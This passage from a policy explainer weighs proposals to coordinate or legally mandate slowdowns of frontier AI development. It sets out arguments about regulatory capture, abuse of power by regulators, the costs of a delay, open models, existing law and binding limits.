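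| Barnett and Scher | Governments, with control of chips | Agreement between the US and China |

The employees' *Pacing the Frontier* letter does not fit the table because it asked for tools rather than a particular limit. John Schulman, a signatory who co-founded OpenAI and is now at Thinking Machines, wrote on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that he would like companies to start designing coordination mechanisms before the government gets involved. Starting that design work would be an easy first step for almost every proposal here.

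Watney doubts that anyone should rely on a single plan. He expects AI policy to change little for long periods and then suddenly after a shock, so he wants experts to draft laws and train officials before the next shock. He also warns that one failure can undo progress elsewhere. For example, antitrust uncertainty could end voluntary cooperation on safety. His approach would raise the chances of several steps at once, but it does not settle when developers should slow down.

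### Would coordination protect the largest companies?

Many critics, including David Sacks, see Amodei's plan as regulatory capture. Sacks argues, as quoted in Ya Libnan, that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the rules would not work for the many small, customised models that businesses use. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares the plan to established drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that generic drugs never reach the market.

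The cost argument is sound but limited. If audits cost $50 million a year, they would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, but 10% for one that earns $500 million. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objects to both the cost of the rules and who writes them. In The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he argues that a small group of companies with shared commercial interests should not write them "behind an antitrust waiver".

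Amodei answers that his proposed law would apply only to frontier developers. This would spare most small companies, but a newcomer would face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor. The government could reduce that cost by paying for the tests. Exempting newcomers altogether would be riskier, because a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large company's.

A delay could also preserve the existing order of companies, because if everyone stops for three months, the leader is still in front. If only the leader stops, competition increases, but so does the chance that a less careful company takes the lead. According to Felstead, Anthropic warned in June that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

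### Who controls the regulator?

Officials at a body that can stop every frontier developer could misuse that power. A government could use it to favour a friendly company or to keep the best models for itself. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, sees this risk of misuse as the main weakness of Amodei's plan. Freedom Bunker reports his complaint that Amodei writes for pages about aligning AI but never discusses aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. Altman and Brockman also argue that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

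Supporters of regulation can point out that officials already have some of this power, with fewer limits than a law could set. Fortune described the summer's restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI as having few rules and little transparency. A law could require published reasons, a quick court appeal and an expiry date for every order. These protections would make abuse harder, but each would also slow the regulator.

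Even Barnett and Scher accept part of the objection. They rate the risk of a bad and lasting political order, such as a global dictatorship, as medium under their own plan. They give the same rating if governments continue to regulate lightly, and a high rating if the US government races to build advanced AI itself.

### What would a delay cost?

AI could speed up medical research, so delaying it might lead to more deaths. Amodei takes this seriously, and wrote that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. Suppose future AI would save a million lives a year, and a three-month delay pushed all those benefits back by three months. The delay would lead to 250,000 more deaths. But if it also reduced the chance of a disaster that would kill a billion people by more than 0.025 percentage points, it would prevent more deaths than it caused, on average.

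The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether a delay would reduce the risk at all. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He believes researchers can learn a lot from today's models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. A sceptic can reply that researchers will always learn more from the next model, so there will always be a reason to build it. A delay with no research plan would have the drawbacks of waiting without reducing the risk.

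What people lose from a slowdown also depends on what developers delay. Doctors and scientists can keep using existing models while a company postpones a training run. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk thought that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would deprive the public of many of the benefits without removing the risks of internal use.

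### The case for competition, open models and existing law

Many people who reject coordinated delays think dispersed power and ordinary law deal with AI's dangers better. When several companies compete, customers can leave one with a bad safety record, and no single company's mistake affects everyone. Competing developers also try different safety methods, whereas a common standard could commit all of them to the same error.

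This argument also applies to open models. Anyone can inspect them for flaws, and a hospital or a small country can run one without depending on a company that might cut it off. Security teams can adapt them to find weaknesses in their own systems. Restricting open models would leave these users dependent on the few companies that critics already consider too powerful.

Enforcing existing law requires no new agency and no agreement about the future of AI. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Joe Biden, argued that current laws already deal with dangerous or defective products and that "there's no AI exemption", as Mondaq reports. Courts can apply general duties of care to new facts, while a technical limit may be obsolete within a year. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and argue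 that companies can hold safety talks without one.

This case is persuasive for limited, visible harms, because customers, courts and competitors can respond to them. It is weaker for a disaster whose damages no company could pay. Competition also can't correct a mistake once a dangerous model's weights are public, although supporters of open models would answer that, for most models, the benefits to defenders outweigh that risk.

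### The case for binding limits

Those who want binding limits argue that a single careless developer could harm everyone, so voluntary promises are inadequate even if most companies keep them. Ya Libnan quotes Amodei's conclusion that "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." Diario TI reports that he compares such rules to those for aircraft and medicines, where companies compete but must first meet safety requirements.

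Supporters can also point to a failed call for voluntary action. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked developers to pause their largest training runs for six months. Felstead notes that tens of thousands of people signed its letter but no lab paused, probably because none could be confident that the others would follow. A law would give each company that confidence if the government enforced it.

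Some supporters doubt that the current proposals are strict enough. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with requiring risk reports and audits but thinks a company could satisfy both without becoming safer. He notes that Anthropic already has one safety framework for California's law and a separate policy of its own. Barnett and Scher would go further because they think extinction is the likely result of the current course.

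Barnett and Scher argue that building the ability to stop AI development should be uncontroversial, even among people who don't want to stop it yet. This is a reasonable compromise, since verification takes years to build and governments can't wait for an emergency to start. But opponents have a reason to resist even this step, because once governments can see and stop every large training run, a future government could decide to use that power for purposes unrelated to safety without having to create a new institution.
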